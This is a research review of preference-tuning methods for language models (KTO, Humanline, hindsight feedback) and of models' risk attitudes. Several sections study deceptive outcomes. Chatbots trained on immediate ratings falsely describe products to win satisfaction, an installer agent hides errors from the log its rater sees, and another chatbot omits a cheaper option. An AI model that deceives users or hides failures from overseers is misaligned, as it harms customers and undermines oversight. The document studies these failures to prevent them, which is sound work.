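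Recent guides and applied papers recommend KTO mainly for the kind of data it accepts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a system that sends alerts to caregivers, who either act on an alert or dismiss it. This gives a yes-or-no signal for each alert but no pairs to compare, so the guide recommends KTO. *Direct Image-to-Modern Vietnamese Translation of Han-Nom Manuscripts via Multimodal RLHF Preference Alignment* (2026) describes it as suitable when examples of bad translations are noisy, sparse or not fully paired with good ones. Researchers also use KTO as a standard point of comparison. *From Baselines to Preferences* (2026) tests it alongside DPO on classifying texts about mental health, and warns that such methods can be very sensitive to the balance between classes.

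The comparison with DPO has become less one-sided. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained models on one kind of text and tested them on another. In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B learned from preferences about summaries of Reddit posts and then summarised news articles. GPT-5-nano compared its summaries with reference summaries from the news dataset. The win rates depended heavily on the supervised examples the model had seen first:

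| Supervised examples | Preference data | KTO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Reddit | 51.1% | 38.3% |
| Reddit and news | Reddit | 55.4% | 68.5% |
| News | Reddit | 56.4% | 56.8% |
| Synthetic news | Synthetic news | 83.0% | 78.5% |

Neither method is consistently better, and changing the training data affected the results more than changing the loss function. Supervised training on the synthetic news summaries alone reached 83.4%, slightly more than either method. The results with synthetic data are also inflated, because the preference data labeled a larger model's summary as better than the reference summary, and the test measured how often the model beat reference summaries. Karouzos and colleagues found that synthetic data also made the models' answers less varied.

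### What counts as a gain

KTO measures gains and losses as changes in the log-probability of a text, whereas Tversky and Kahneman's experiments used amounts of money that a participant might win or lose. A warning about a dangerous drug interaction and a joke both have a reward of 3.0 once the model is 20 times as likely to give them. The reward doesn't measure what happens to the person who reads the answer. A spelling mistake and dangerous medical advice, the pair that Whitfill and Slocum used to criticise plain comparisons, also get the same "bad" label in KTO.

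KTO also involves a different kind of uncertainty from prospect theory. In prospect theory, a person weighs the possible results of one choice, whereas KTO averages over examples in a dataset. With $\beta$ and the weights at 1 and the reference point at 0, two good answers with rewards of 1 have a total loss of 0.54, while rewards of 2 and 0 give 0.62. Ethayarajh and colleagues call the curvature above the reference point risk aversion, but it spreads improvement across many good answers. Below the reference point, the pattern reverses. Two good answers with rewards of −1 have a total loss of 1.46, while rewards of −2 and 0 give 1.38, so training can reduce the loss by lowering one answer's reward to raise the other's. Neither effect teaches the model whether a user would prefer a safe investment or a gamble.

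Nobody measured the risk attitudes of the annotators or users. Based on benchmark results, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ of 0.1 in most cases, less if the model has already trained on the same data, and up to 0.5 if it already performs very well. A person's attitude to risk should not depend on how the language model was trained, so these values are optimiser settings, not estimates of a human trait. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that a value function for monetary gambles almost certainly differs from how people perceive the quality of text.

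The labels "good" and "bad" in these experiments came from comparisons, so the answer an annotator preferred became a "good" example even when both answers were terrible. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that comparisons cannot reveal how far an answer's reward is from a fixed reference point, because adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes that distance but leaves all the preferences unchanged. Labels that people give to individual answers could contain this information, which is an advantage of KTO's format.

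Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, train an agent to maximise the full prospect-theory value of its total reward, including loss aversion and probability weighting. The best policy may need to track the reward earned so far and, because of probability weighting, choose actions at random. KTO needs neither this memory nor this randomness because it never evaluates a distribution of outcomes. Lepel and Barakat assume that the developer already knows the person's value and weighting functions, and leave learning them from human feedback to future work.

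### Weights that usually favour gains

The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ replace prospect theory's loss-aversion parameter, but they depend on whether an answer is labeled good or bad, not on whether its reward is a gain or a loss. An answer labeled good has the weight $\lambda_D$ even when its reward is below the reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect the labels to match gains and losses by the end of training, when good answers should be above the reference point and bad ones below it. They suggest a more exact scheme as future work.

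If $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of good and bad examples, they recommend choosing weights so that

$$1\le\frac{\lambda_D\,n_D}{\lambda_U\,n_U}\le\frac{3}{2}.$$

With one good example for every ten bad ones, the weight on bad examples, $\lambda_U$, would be 1 and the weight on good examples, $\lambda_D$, would be between 10 and 15. Adjusted for the number of examples of each kind, good answers count at least as much as bad ones and usually more, the reverse of loss aversion. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that most benchmarks reward producing good answers more than avoiding bad ones, and that the opposite weighting may suit tasks such as preventing toxic language.

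When bad answers counted twice as much as good ones, a weighting close to human loss aversion, Zephyr's scores fell to 47.0 on GSM8K and 30.5 on BBH. Doubling the weight of good answers instead gave 43.0 and 45.3, which were also lower than the scores with equal weights.

The weights do control something like a tolerance for bad outcomes. Suppose different people mark the same answer, and a share $q$ of them mark it as bad. KTO pushes the answer's probability up if

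$$(1-q)\,\lambda_D>q\,\lambda_U.$$

If good and bad labels have equal weight, training favours an answer as long as fewer than 50% of people object to it. The limit rises to 60% if good labels weigh 1.5 times as much as bad ones, and falls to 31% if bad labels weigh 2.25 times as much as good ones. A developer could choose this limit by considering how much harm a bad answer does. For the caregivers' alerts, a missed emergency is far worse than a false alarm, but a developer can't tell how much worse from a record of which alerts people dismissed.

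### Saturation and wrong labels

Another explanation for KTO's performance does not involve human values at all. If $z=r-z_0$, the size of the update that an example causes is proportional to

$$\sigma(\beta z)\big(1-\sigma(\beta z)\big).$$

In KTO, the factor that scales each example's gradient is 0.25 at the reference point and 0.018 when $\beta z$ is 4 or −4, about 14 times smaller. A "good" answer to which the model now assigns a very low probability therefore has almost no effect on training. In DPO, such examples have the greatest influence. If the model scores the preferred answer 4 units below the rejected one, the corresponding factor is 0.98 out of a maximum of 1.

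Ignoring these examples helps if many of them are mistakes. Suppose 20% of the labels on a type of good answer are wrong. With equal weights of 1 and $u=\beta z$, its average KTO loss is

$$0.8\,\big(1-\sigma(u)\big)+0.2\,\sigma(u)=0.8-0.6\,\sigma(u),$$

which still falls as $u$ rises. The errors weaken the signal but do not change its direction. With a logarithmic loss, the best value of $\sigma(u)$ would be 0.8, so training would stop raising the answer's probability once the model had matched the error rate. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves a similar result for reward models that learn from comparisons, and it needs no assumptions about how people value gains and losses.

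Ethayarajh and colleagues offer both this explanation and the one from prospect theory. Their ablations cannot separate the two, because a curve that flattens for large losses represents both risk seeking and a tendency to ignore outliers. In their advice to practitioners, however, they expect DPO to work better than KTO when preference data contain little noise and few contradictions. If KTO worked because it described how people value answers, cleaner data should not remove its advantage. This advice, along with the way they choose $\beta$ and the weights, suggests that KTO's curve helps mainly as a tool for optimisation.

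To test whether the value function in Kahneman–Tversky Optimization represents people, researchers could measure each annotator's own value function and train two models, one with that function and one with another person's. If the method does represent people, annotators should prefer the model trained with their own function.

The same mechanism can suppress real disagreement. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a bold piece of financial advice and 40% prefer a cautious one. With equal weights, each KTO update makes the bold advice more likely relative to the cautious advice, so the cautious minority gets an assistant that reflects the majority's attitude to risk. DPO's best policy also depends on the starting model. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, it would still give the cautious advice more often if the starting model was at least 58 times as likely to give it as the bold advice. Ethayarajh and colleagues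 present KTO's behaviour as an advantage when feedback is contradictory, but also warn that always siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

### Humanline and perceived probability

The 2024 paper left out probability weighting because people do not see the full range of answers a language model could give. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) restored it in *Humanline* to explain why online training, which keeps drawing new answers from the model, usually works better than offline training on a fixed set of answers. They propose that training should use answers in proportion to how likely people perceive them to be, and that a model's own recent answers come closer to this than answers from other models.

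There are far too many possible answers to measure how likely each one seems to people, so Liu and colleagues assume that people distort the probabilities of texts as they distort the odds of monetary gambles. Any particular long answer is very unlikely, and for small probabilities Tversky and Kahneman's weight is roughly $p^{\gamma}$. If $\gamma$ is 0.61, an answer that is 1,000 times as likely as another seems only about 68 times as likely.

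The description–experience gap makes this assumption questionable. Participants in those gambles read the odds, but chatbot users learn how common errors are from the answers they happen to see, so they may underweight rare errors instead of overweighting them.

Liu and colleagues make two changes to existing losses, including those of DPO and KTO. Every few training steps, they replace the reference model with the previous version of the model being trained. They also clip each token's probability ratio to between 0.22 and 4.48 before computing the loss. Their theoretical procedure simulates perceived probabilities by ignoring tokens whose ratio falls below a random threshold. They prove that the clipping in PPO is a special case of this procedure and conclude that PPO already contains a human perceptual bias.

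The proof is less informative about people than this conclusion implies. The distribution of the random threshold depends on $\gamma$, which is between 0 and 1 for most people. Liu and colleagues turn the random threshold into PPO's fixed one by letting the parameter in $\gamma$'s place grow without limit. This is mathematically valid, but the result no longer corresponds to a human value of $\gamma$.

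When Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to follow instructions, the online versions of DPO, KTO and GRPO (a simpler relative of PPO) had win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as the offline versions. With the two changes, offline training matched online training, and for GRPO it was more than six times as fast. However, the fixed data had to be of good quality, and results were significantly worse on the quarter of the answers to which the starting model assigned the lowest probabilities.

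Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model, which changes the standard of comparison but does not distort any probabilities. Closing the gap completely still required clipping. Liu and colleagues chose the clipping range because it gave the best results, and the same range worked for mathematics, where the rewards came from correct answers and formatting instead of human opinions. They suggest that the range may have worked there because mathematical reasoning still uses human language. A simpler explanation is that limiting extreme updates stabilises training. In the instruction-following experiments, a reward model supplied the feedback and GPT-4.1 judged the results, so those experiments did not test how people perceive probability either.

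### Safety labels in control tasks

*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) adapts KTO's loss to robots and other agents that act over many steps. Annotators choose which of two clips shows better performance and mark each clip as safe or unsafe. The policy learns from the comparisons through contrastive preference learning and from the safety labels through a loss like KTO's. In this loss, a clip's score is $\beta$ times the discounted sum of its actions' log-ratios, and the reference point is the average score of the clips in the dataset.

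Gong and colleagues treat safety as a constraint instead of adding the two losses together. The policy should perform as well as possible while keeping the safety loss low enough. They report that their method learned safe policies with high rewards from both simulated and human feedback and outperformed earlier methods.

An "unsafe" label is closer to an ordinary loss than a thumbs-down on a paragraph is, but it does not record the size of the harm or its probability. Suppose a manoeuvre causes a collision one time in ten, and annotators label each clip by what happened in it. Nine clips out of ten are labelled "safe", so training on the safety loss makes the model more likely to choose the manoeuvre unless each unsafe label weighs more than nine times as much as a safe one. The right weight depends on how bad a collision is, which the labels do not show.

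## Feedback given before and after the consequences are known

Annotators who mark a robot's manoeuvre as safe or unsafe have seen how it ended, but people usually rate a chatbot's advice straight after the conversation, before acting on it. They can judge whether the advice was clear and polite but have to guess whether it will work, and much of the information behind that guess comes from the chatbot.

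### Rating a forecast

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and asks a shop's chatbot which of three models has it, but none does. If the chatbot says so, the shopper buys nothing. If it falsely says that one model has 8K, the shopper buys that model and discovers the mistake at home. Let a suitable television be worth 1 to the shopper, no purchase 0, and an unsuitable television −1.

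At the end of the conversation, the misled shopper expects a value of 1 and the properly advised shopper expects 0. If ratings follow these expectations, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that 73% of raters will prefer the false answer. After delivery, the values are −1 and 0, and the model predicts that 73% will prefer the truthful answer. The shopper wants the same thing at both times, but a reward model fitted to the early ratings scores the false answer one point higher. Training on that score makes such answers more common.

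This problem is different from people mispredicting their feelings, because the shopper may know exactly how much they would enjoy an 8K television and be wrong only about whether they have bought one.

### Simulated customers who learn the outcome

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with simulated shops. Each shop offers three versions of a product, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot receives a table of these features, with some left unspecified. Another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, plays the customer, who needs one particular feature and in some cases also wants the lowest price. The customer has to ask the chatbot about the features, and then buys one of the three products or nothing.

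The training data come from a simulated customer who visits two shops and chooses the one with the better service. With immediate feedback, the customer chooses without knowing how the purchases turned out. With what Liang and colleagues call partial hindsight, a language model simulates the outcome, such as whether the television has 8K resolution, and the customer chooses after learning it. The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons for each task and used them to train smaller models as chatbots.

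They also calculated a "true utility" for each visit. It is −1 if the product lacks the required feature and 0 if the customer buys nothing. Otherwise, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who pays $1,860 when a suitable television costs $1,438 has a utility of 0.77. The results for Llama 2 7B were:

| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
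|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Only an unsuitable purchase has a negative utility, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the customers bought something without the feature they needed. They were almost perfectly satisfied with the service. Hindsight training made customers less satisfied but raised their utility to 0.18, which is still low. It could not have reached 1 because some shops had nothing suitable to sell.

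In one test, a table listed two 8K televisions, at $1,860 and $1,438, and a third television at $1,010 with no resolution specified. After training on immediate feedback, the chatbot described the third as an 8K television and recommended it. After hindsight training, it recommended the $1,438 television.

Liang and colleagues found the same pattern with restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on question answering in HaluEval, a test of whether a model can recognise false statements, also fell from 57% to 50% after shopping training with immediate feedback, but was 58% after hindsight training. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) likewise reports that reinforcement learning from human feedback made models more indifferent to the truth.

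### The formal argument for hindsight

If $U$ is the utility that follows from a state of the world $s$, Liang and colleagues distinguish two averages:

$$V_{\text{foresight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}[U(s)],\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}[U(s)].$$

Here $b$ is what the rater believes after the conversation and $P$ is the simulator's estimate of the world. The chatbot can raise the first average by changing the rater's beliefs, but it can't raise the second this way if the simulator has no access to the conversation. This holds even if the simulator is inaccurate.

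Liang and colleagues also prove that a long enough view of the consequences is nearly as good as a complete one. Suppose rewards at each step lie between 0 and 1, the discount factor is $\gamma$, and raters follow the Bradley–Terry model after seeing $N$ steps of what happens. The difference in value that determines their choice is then within

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}}{1-\gamma}$$

of the difference they would use if they saw everything. At a discount factor of 0.9, this limit is 9 with no hindsight, 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. At 0.99 it is still about 60 after 50 steps, so people who care about the distant future need much more hindsight. The theorem covers only the error from stopping early, and assumes that whatever the raters see is accurate.

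### Results with human shoppers

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online. Each received a shopping requirement, questioned one of two chatbots, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
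|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that surveyed customers only at the end of the chat would have seen almost no difference between these chatbots, even though the later measures differ by far more than chance would explain. But the participants spent no money and shopped for features that someone else had chosen, so the study shows how they judged a purchase, not how they would experience owning the product. The regret rate is based on decisions to return a product, so it is neither a rating of an emotion nor a measure of shortfall regret.

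Hindsight training also produced a new kind of bad advice. In one test, two dishwashers had the adjustable racks the customer needed, one at $950 and the other at $770. The chatbot mentioned only the $950 model, and the customer bought it. With partial hindsight, the customer learns whether the purchased dishwasher has the right racks but not that a cheaper one was available, and so has no reason to be dissatisfied. Liang and colleagues also tried "oracle" hindsight, which reveals everything relevant, but few real customers would have that much information.

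### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study what training does when raters have incomplete evidence. In their main example, an AI agent installs software on a user's computer, and the rater sees only a log of the work. The agent can add a command that keeps error messages out of the log. If the log does not mention a program, the rater cannot tell whether the agent never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error.

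Suppose a successful installation is worth 10, no attempt 0, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −6, and that installation succeeds half the time. An agent that leaves errors visible averages 2.5, while one that hides them averages 2. But a rater who thinks a silent log has only a 10% chance of concealing a failure, and otherwise means no attempt, values that log at −0.6, so hiding errors appears to average 4.7. Leaving errors visible looks better only if the rater is more than 83% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure.

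In general, if $G$ is the true return, $o$ is what the rater sees and $B(s'\mid o)$ is how likely the rater thinks it is that $s'$ is what really happened, ordinary training raises

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B(s'\mid o(s))\,G(s').$$

Raters judge how good a run of behaviour looks, which can differ from how good it is. Lang and colleagues prove a theorem about cases where the same behaviour always looks the same to the rater. If the policy that looks best is worse than the truly best policy but looks better to raters, it must have at least one of two faults. The first is deceptive inflation, where raters overestimate the agent's work more than they would under the best policy, which makes the work look better. The other is overjustification, where the agent gives up real value to stop raters from underestimating it. For example, an agent might print a long report of a successful installation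 that the user would rather not read, because the rater would take a short log as a sign that it had skipped the job.

The proof assumes that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and that developers have unlimited data. It also doesn't cover agents that describe their own results to the rater, as the shop's chatbot does. Such agents can mislead the rater more directly.

A developer who knew what the raters believed could correct for it, but only partly. Adding some amount $G'(s)$ to the return of each run leaves every answer unchanged if

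$$\sum_s B(s\mid o)\,G'(s)=0\quad\text{for every observation } o.$$

For instance, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent would have hidden an error. If a rater thinks the two kinds of agent are equally likely, a value of 10 for each produces the same feedback as 110 for the agent that would have hidden an error and −90 for the one that would not, because both pairs average 10. No amount of this feedback can rule out the second pair, which would teach the agent to hide errors. In other tasks, the feedback leaves no such ambiguity. Accounting for the rater's beliefs led to the best policy in three of four simulated settings, while ordinary training did so in none, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three to luck.

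### Engagement and considered preferences

Social media companies face a related problem because they infer what users want from what users do in the moment. Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted whether a user would, for example, reply to a tweet, repost it or linger on it. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues surveyed 806 users in February 2023 about the first ten tweets the algorithm had selected for them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The survey mixed the two sets together.

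Users valued the algorithm's tweets slightly more overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) but its political tweets less (by 0.18). The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24). Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so time spent was a poor guide to which political tweets people said they wanted.

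Milli and colleagues also re-ranked the tweets by users' stated preferences. This reduced anger and partisanship, but the reduction in hostility came mostly from removing attacks on the reader's own side. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to rank, so a larger pool might give a different result. People also answered the survey soon after reading each tweet, so the study compares their reactions with their reflections, both made without knowledge of later consequences.

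In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) had eight people rate their everyday chatbot conversations immediately and again when a related email arrived, an average of 44 hours later. Of the 71 conversations with both ratings, trust fell in 32 and rose in 8, a difference that was just statistically significant (p = 0.045). One participant said in an interview that they had confidently passed on ChatGPT's account of a workplace policy, then learned from a colleague that the policy had been repealed.

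This weakly supports the shopping results. Most of the conversations were about homework, trust was the only one of five measures to change significantly, and an email on the same topic does not prove that anyone had acted on the advice.

### Luck and outcome bias

Ratings given after the outcome is known have their own biases. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) distinguishes hindsight bias, in which people who know an outcome overestimate how likely it was, from outcome bias, in which they think less of a decision because it turned out badly.

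*Twin-2K-500* (2025) repeats, with more than 2,000 people, Baron and Hershey's 1988 test of outcome bias. Participants rated a doctor's decision to perform heart surgery from −3 to 3. The average rating was 1.66 when the patient survived and 0.88 when the patient died. The operation's death rate was 8% in the version where the patient survived and 2% in the version where the patient died, so participants rated the safer decision lower on average.

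An assistant trained on ratings given after the outcome is known would be penalized when good advice happened to turn out badly. With enough ratings, good and bad luck should roughly cancel if people rate each outcome by its value, but they don't cancel if people only choose the better of two outcomes. Suppose an investment tip gains 1 point nine times out of ten and loses 20 points the tenth time, for an average loss of 1.1. Raters who compare one result of the tip with doing nothing will prefer the tip 90% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model that scores only the advice will then score the tip about 2.2 higher than doing nothing on its log-odds scale.

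In simulation, unlike in real life, a developer can avoid this problem by running the same advice 100 times and showing the rater the whole range of results. The rater then judges the advice by all its possible outcomes instead of one that may have been lucky or unlucky. Liang and colleagues did not need to do this, because chance plays little part in whether a television has 8K resolution. Their results are good evidence that hindsight discourages false claims, but they do not show how it works for investments or medical treatment, where chance matters more.

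Showing the whole range of possible outcomes would also preserve information about risk attitudes, which ratings of single outcomes leave out. Liang and colleagues suggest adapting simulated outcomes to users' different risk tolerances in future work.

### How good the simulator has to be

If the simulator doesn't see the conversation, the chatbot's wording can't make its predictions more optimistic, but the chatbot can still exploit a consistent error in them. For example, if the simulator wrongly predicts that refurbished laptops never break, a chatbot that always recommends them will get excellent ratings.

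Liang and colleagues tested a weaker simulator by using the chatbot's own base model, Llama 2 7B, to predict outcomes. With PPO, true utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 with the larger model and −0.71 with immediate feedback. This answers the objection for simple purchases such as a television, whose suitability can be checked against a table of features. No such table exists for a career change.

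The simulated customers may also differ from real ones. In a check with 30 people for each of ten scenarios, the language model preferred the same shop as the majority every time, but ten matches out of ten would still occur about 5% of the time if the true rate of agreement were 74%. Larger studies of customer-service tasks have found such differences. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 people and finds that the simulated ones were more cooperative, complained less when things went wrong and often gave higher ratings. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) finds that simulated users made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. The simulated users also represented speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English least accurately.

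Neither study tested hindsight training. But a simulated customer who seldom complains could miss some of the disappointment that hindsight feedback is meant to capture, so developers should compare a sample of simulated ratings with ratings from people who have experienced the results.

### Consequences that come too late

Some consequences take longer to appear than developers are likely to wait before collecting feedback. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that people felt about 2.5 percentage points more positive during conversations with an AI that sought a relationship than with one that avoided it. This benefit shrank over repeated sessions, and a month of use did not improve their long-term well-being. Ratings collected after each conversation would still have favoured the relationship-seeking AI throughout.

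Developers can use earlier signals instead. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that uses the user's next message as short-term hindsight. If someone asks for a yes or no, gets a paragraph and complains, the method checks which words the model would have been less likely to write had it known about the complaint. Training then makes those words less likely. This catches mistakes that users notice during the conversation, but it would miss the wrong television because the shopper would have said thank you and ended the chat before discovering the problem.

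Positive feedback at the end of a conversation can also be misleading. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of training a chatbot already in public use, reports that people tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and friendly goodbyes are common, but often gave none to a useful clarifying question earlier. The developers stopped using models of these reactions as a direct training target and kept them only as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers.

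Another approach is to predict later behaviour. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) builds a reward from separate predictions of several kinds of user behaviour, each over a known period, so developers can see which behaviour a model is exploiting and change how it counts towards the reward. These are still forecasts, but unlike a single satisfaction score, they can be checked against what users later do.

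Collecting feedback later does not settle whether a person's earlier or later judgement should count. Someone who has just lost a job may want comfort tonight, and a year later wish that the assistant had given them blunt advice. The later rating is based on more information about what happened, but the person giving it no longer needs the comfort. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues against replacing immediate preferences with one fixed idea of long-term welfare, and calls for developers to work out when the two conflict and how to balance them.

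## Risk attitudes of aligned language models

People ask chatbots whether to invest their savings or have an operation, so an assistant's attitude to risk can matter even if its developers never chose one. "Attitude to risk" can mean that a language model picks the safer option when choosing between gambles itself, that it correctly predicts when a particular user would do so, or that its developers trained it to avoid answers that could score very badly. None of these implies the others, just as a financial adviser who loves risk can still recognise a cautious client.

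### How language models choose between gambles

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, gave 50 language models five tasks in January 2025, repeating each task 100 times per model:

- Describe yourself as risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse.
- Rate your willingness to take risks from 0 to 10.
- Decide how much of $10 to bet on an asset with a 67% chance of losing the bet and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the bet.
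- Pick one of six gambles, which range from a sure 28 to an even chance of 2 or 70.
- Divide $100 between a share index fund and Treasury bonds, given the average return and volatility of each.

The models' average self-ratings varied widely, from 0 to 8.1, and even models from the same family could differ. But models that invested more than others at the original stakes usually did so at larger stakes too. In the index fund task, the original ranking explained 73% of the variation in the ranking at 10 times the stakes and 95% at 100 times. Models that described themselves as risk-averse also tended to choose more cautiously. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that each model has a stable risk preference, but the ranking could stay the same even if every model became more cautious as the stakes rose.

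The wording of the $10 task is ambiguous. If "winning two and a half times the bet" means a profit of $2.50 per dollar, each dollar bet gains about 16 cents on average, and a risk-neutral investor bets everything. If the $2.50 includes the original dollar, each dollar bet loses about 17 cents on average, and the same investor bets nothing. A model's bet may therefore depend on how it interprets the wording.

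By contrast, Hartley, Hamill and colleagues (2025), in *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour*, applied cumulative prospect theory to several models and found that most were risk-neutral.

### Whether alignment training causes caution

Ouyang and colleagues noticed that models with better safety rankings tended to be more risk averse. The relationship was weak, since safety rankings explained only about 9% of the variation in risk rankings on the self-rating task and 8% on the index fund task. To test whether alignment causes caution, they fine-tuned five models on 178 examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers. The largest changes were in Mistral 7B, which began with the weakest alignment:

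| Task | Mistral before | Mistral after |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated willingness to take risks (0 to 10) | 6.28 | 4.05 |
| Amount bet out of $10 | $5.65 | $1.05 |
| Amount bet out of $100 | $58.75 | $0 |
| Choice of gamble (1 is safest, 6 is riskiest) | 4.05 | 2.00 |
| Investment in the index fund (0 to 10) | 5.84 | 3.49 |

Across the five models, Ouyang and colleagues estimate that a 10% increase in ethics score, the share of test questions a model answers correctly, reduces risk appetite by 2% to 8% of the whole scale. An 8% reduction means betting about 81 cents less out of $10. Mistral's ethics score rose by about 47 percentage points, which implies a fall of about $3.80 in its bet. The bet actually fell by $4.60.

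The estimate is based on only five models. Ouyang and colleagues collected 500 answers from each model, but each has only one value for the change in ethics score. GPT-4o already answered more than 90% of the ethics questions correctly, and neither its score nor its risk-taking changed much. Mistral therefore has a large influence on the result.

It's also unclear that better ethics caused the change. Even a small round of fine-tuning can alter how a model answers unrelated questions, and Mistral's score on a sentiment-recognition test fell from 70% to 17%. Ouyang and colleagues note that the helpfulness and honesty examples never mention the word "risk", yet training on either set alone also made Mistral describe itself as risk-averse every time. This rules out a simple effect of the word, but if three different sets of examples have the same effect, the cause could be the fine-tuning rather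 than the ethics. Fine-tuning the same model on a similar number of neutral questions would help test this.

Ouyang and colleagues then told the models to be risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse. The fully trained Mistral bet nothing under all three instructions, which they interpret as a lasting aversion to risk. But in the index fund task, it invested 3.92, 3.43 and 3.61 respectively, slightly more when told to be risk-averse than risk-neutral. It seems to have mostly stopped responding to the instruction. The version trained only on harmlessness responded strongly, betting $9.00 when told to be risk-loving, $4.39 when told to be risk-neutral and $0.10 when told to be risk-averse. Its risk-loving bet was larger than the original model's, which was $8.16.

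A similar doubt applies to their experiment on business forecasts. The models read transcripts of companies' earnings calls and predicted changes in capital spending on a scale from −1 to 1. The average forecast was 0.124 for the original Mistral and 0.001 for the fully trained version. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this drop to excessive caution, but they scored both "no change" and "no information is provided" as 0. An average near 0 could therefore mean that the model rarely made a forecast, whereas a pessimistic model would have predicted cuts.

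The experiment is good evidence that this fine-tuning made Mistral choose more cautiously, but much weaker evidence that making a model more ethical always reduces its risk-taking.

### Before and after developers' own training

A more realistic test compares a base model, which has only learned to predict text, with the version its developer trained to follow instructions. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) makes this comparison for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, along with two models specialised in mathematics or reasoning.

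On a 13-question test of financial risk tolerance, the instruction-tuned versions were slightly more cautious. Llama's score fell from 27.8 to 25.6 and Qwen's from 26.9 to 22.7, where 23 to 28 is average.

Wang and colleagues also recorded the models' choices between thousands of pairs of lotteries and fitted several utility functions to them. The results below use relative risk aversion, $\gamma$, which is 0 for a risk-neutral person and 0.5 for someone with square-root utility. It gives a lottery a certainty equivalent of

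$$\left(\sum_i p_i\,x_i^{1-\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\gamma)}.$$

The last column applies this formula to an even chance of $100 or $200, worth $150 on average.

| Model | Estimated $\gamma$ | 94% interval | Choices predicted correctly | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | 0.91 | 0.00 to 1.94 | 69.6% | $142 |
| Llama, instruction-tuned | 3.53 | 3.42 to 3.64 | 93.9% | $123 |
| Qwen, base | 0.66 | 0.28 to 1.19 | 74.9% | $144 |
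| Qwen, instruction-tuned | 0.56 | 0.46 to 0.62 | 82.7% | $145 |

Llama became much more risk averse after instruction tuning, but Qwen hardly changed, so these models don't support a general rule that tuning makes models more cautious. Both tuned models' choices were easier to predict than those of their untuned versions. A risk parameter describes a model well only if the model chooses consistently, and Wang and colleagues rightly warn against interpreting one without checking how well it predicts choices.

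Some of their fits need the same caution. The Llama estimates come from Epstein–Zin utility, which economists designed for decisions over time. For a single lottery, it ranks options in almost exactly the same order as an ordinary power function with the same $\gamma$. Yet Wang and colleagues report that the power-type function predicted only 55.8% of the tuned Llama's choices. This is probably because, at a $\gamma$ of 3.5, the utilities of sums of several hundred dollars differ by tiny amounts, and the fitting method discouraged the large scaling factor needed for those differences to affect the predictions. For Qwen, the reported accuracies of the base and tuned versions are identical to two decimal places for six of the seven functions, which suggests a copying error.

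The study can't show whether training changed the models' loss aversion, because its lotteries pay only gains. When a value function with a reference point of zero is fitted to such data, its loss-aversion parameter has no effect on the fit.

Prompts had a larger effect than instruction tuning. The tuned Llama's score on the 13 questions rose to 42.2 when Wang and colleagues asked it to act as an aggressive investor and fell to 14.7 when they asked it to act as a cautious one. Under the same prompts, the base model's scores were only 31.2 and 21.4. Developers' training made these models' risk attitudes easier to change, but Ouyang and colleagues found the opposite in the fully trained Mistral.

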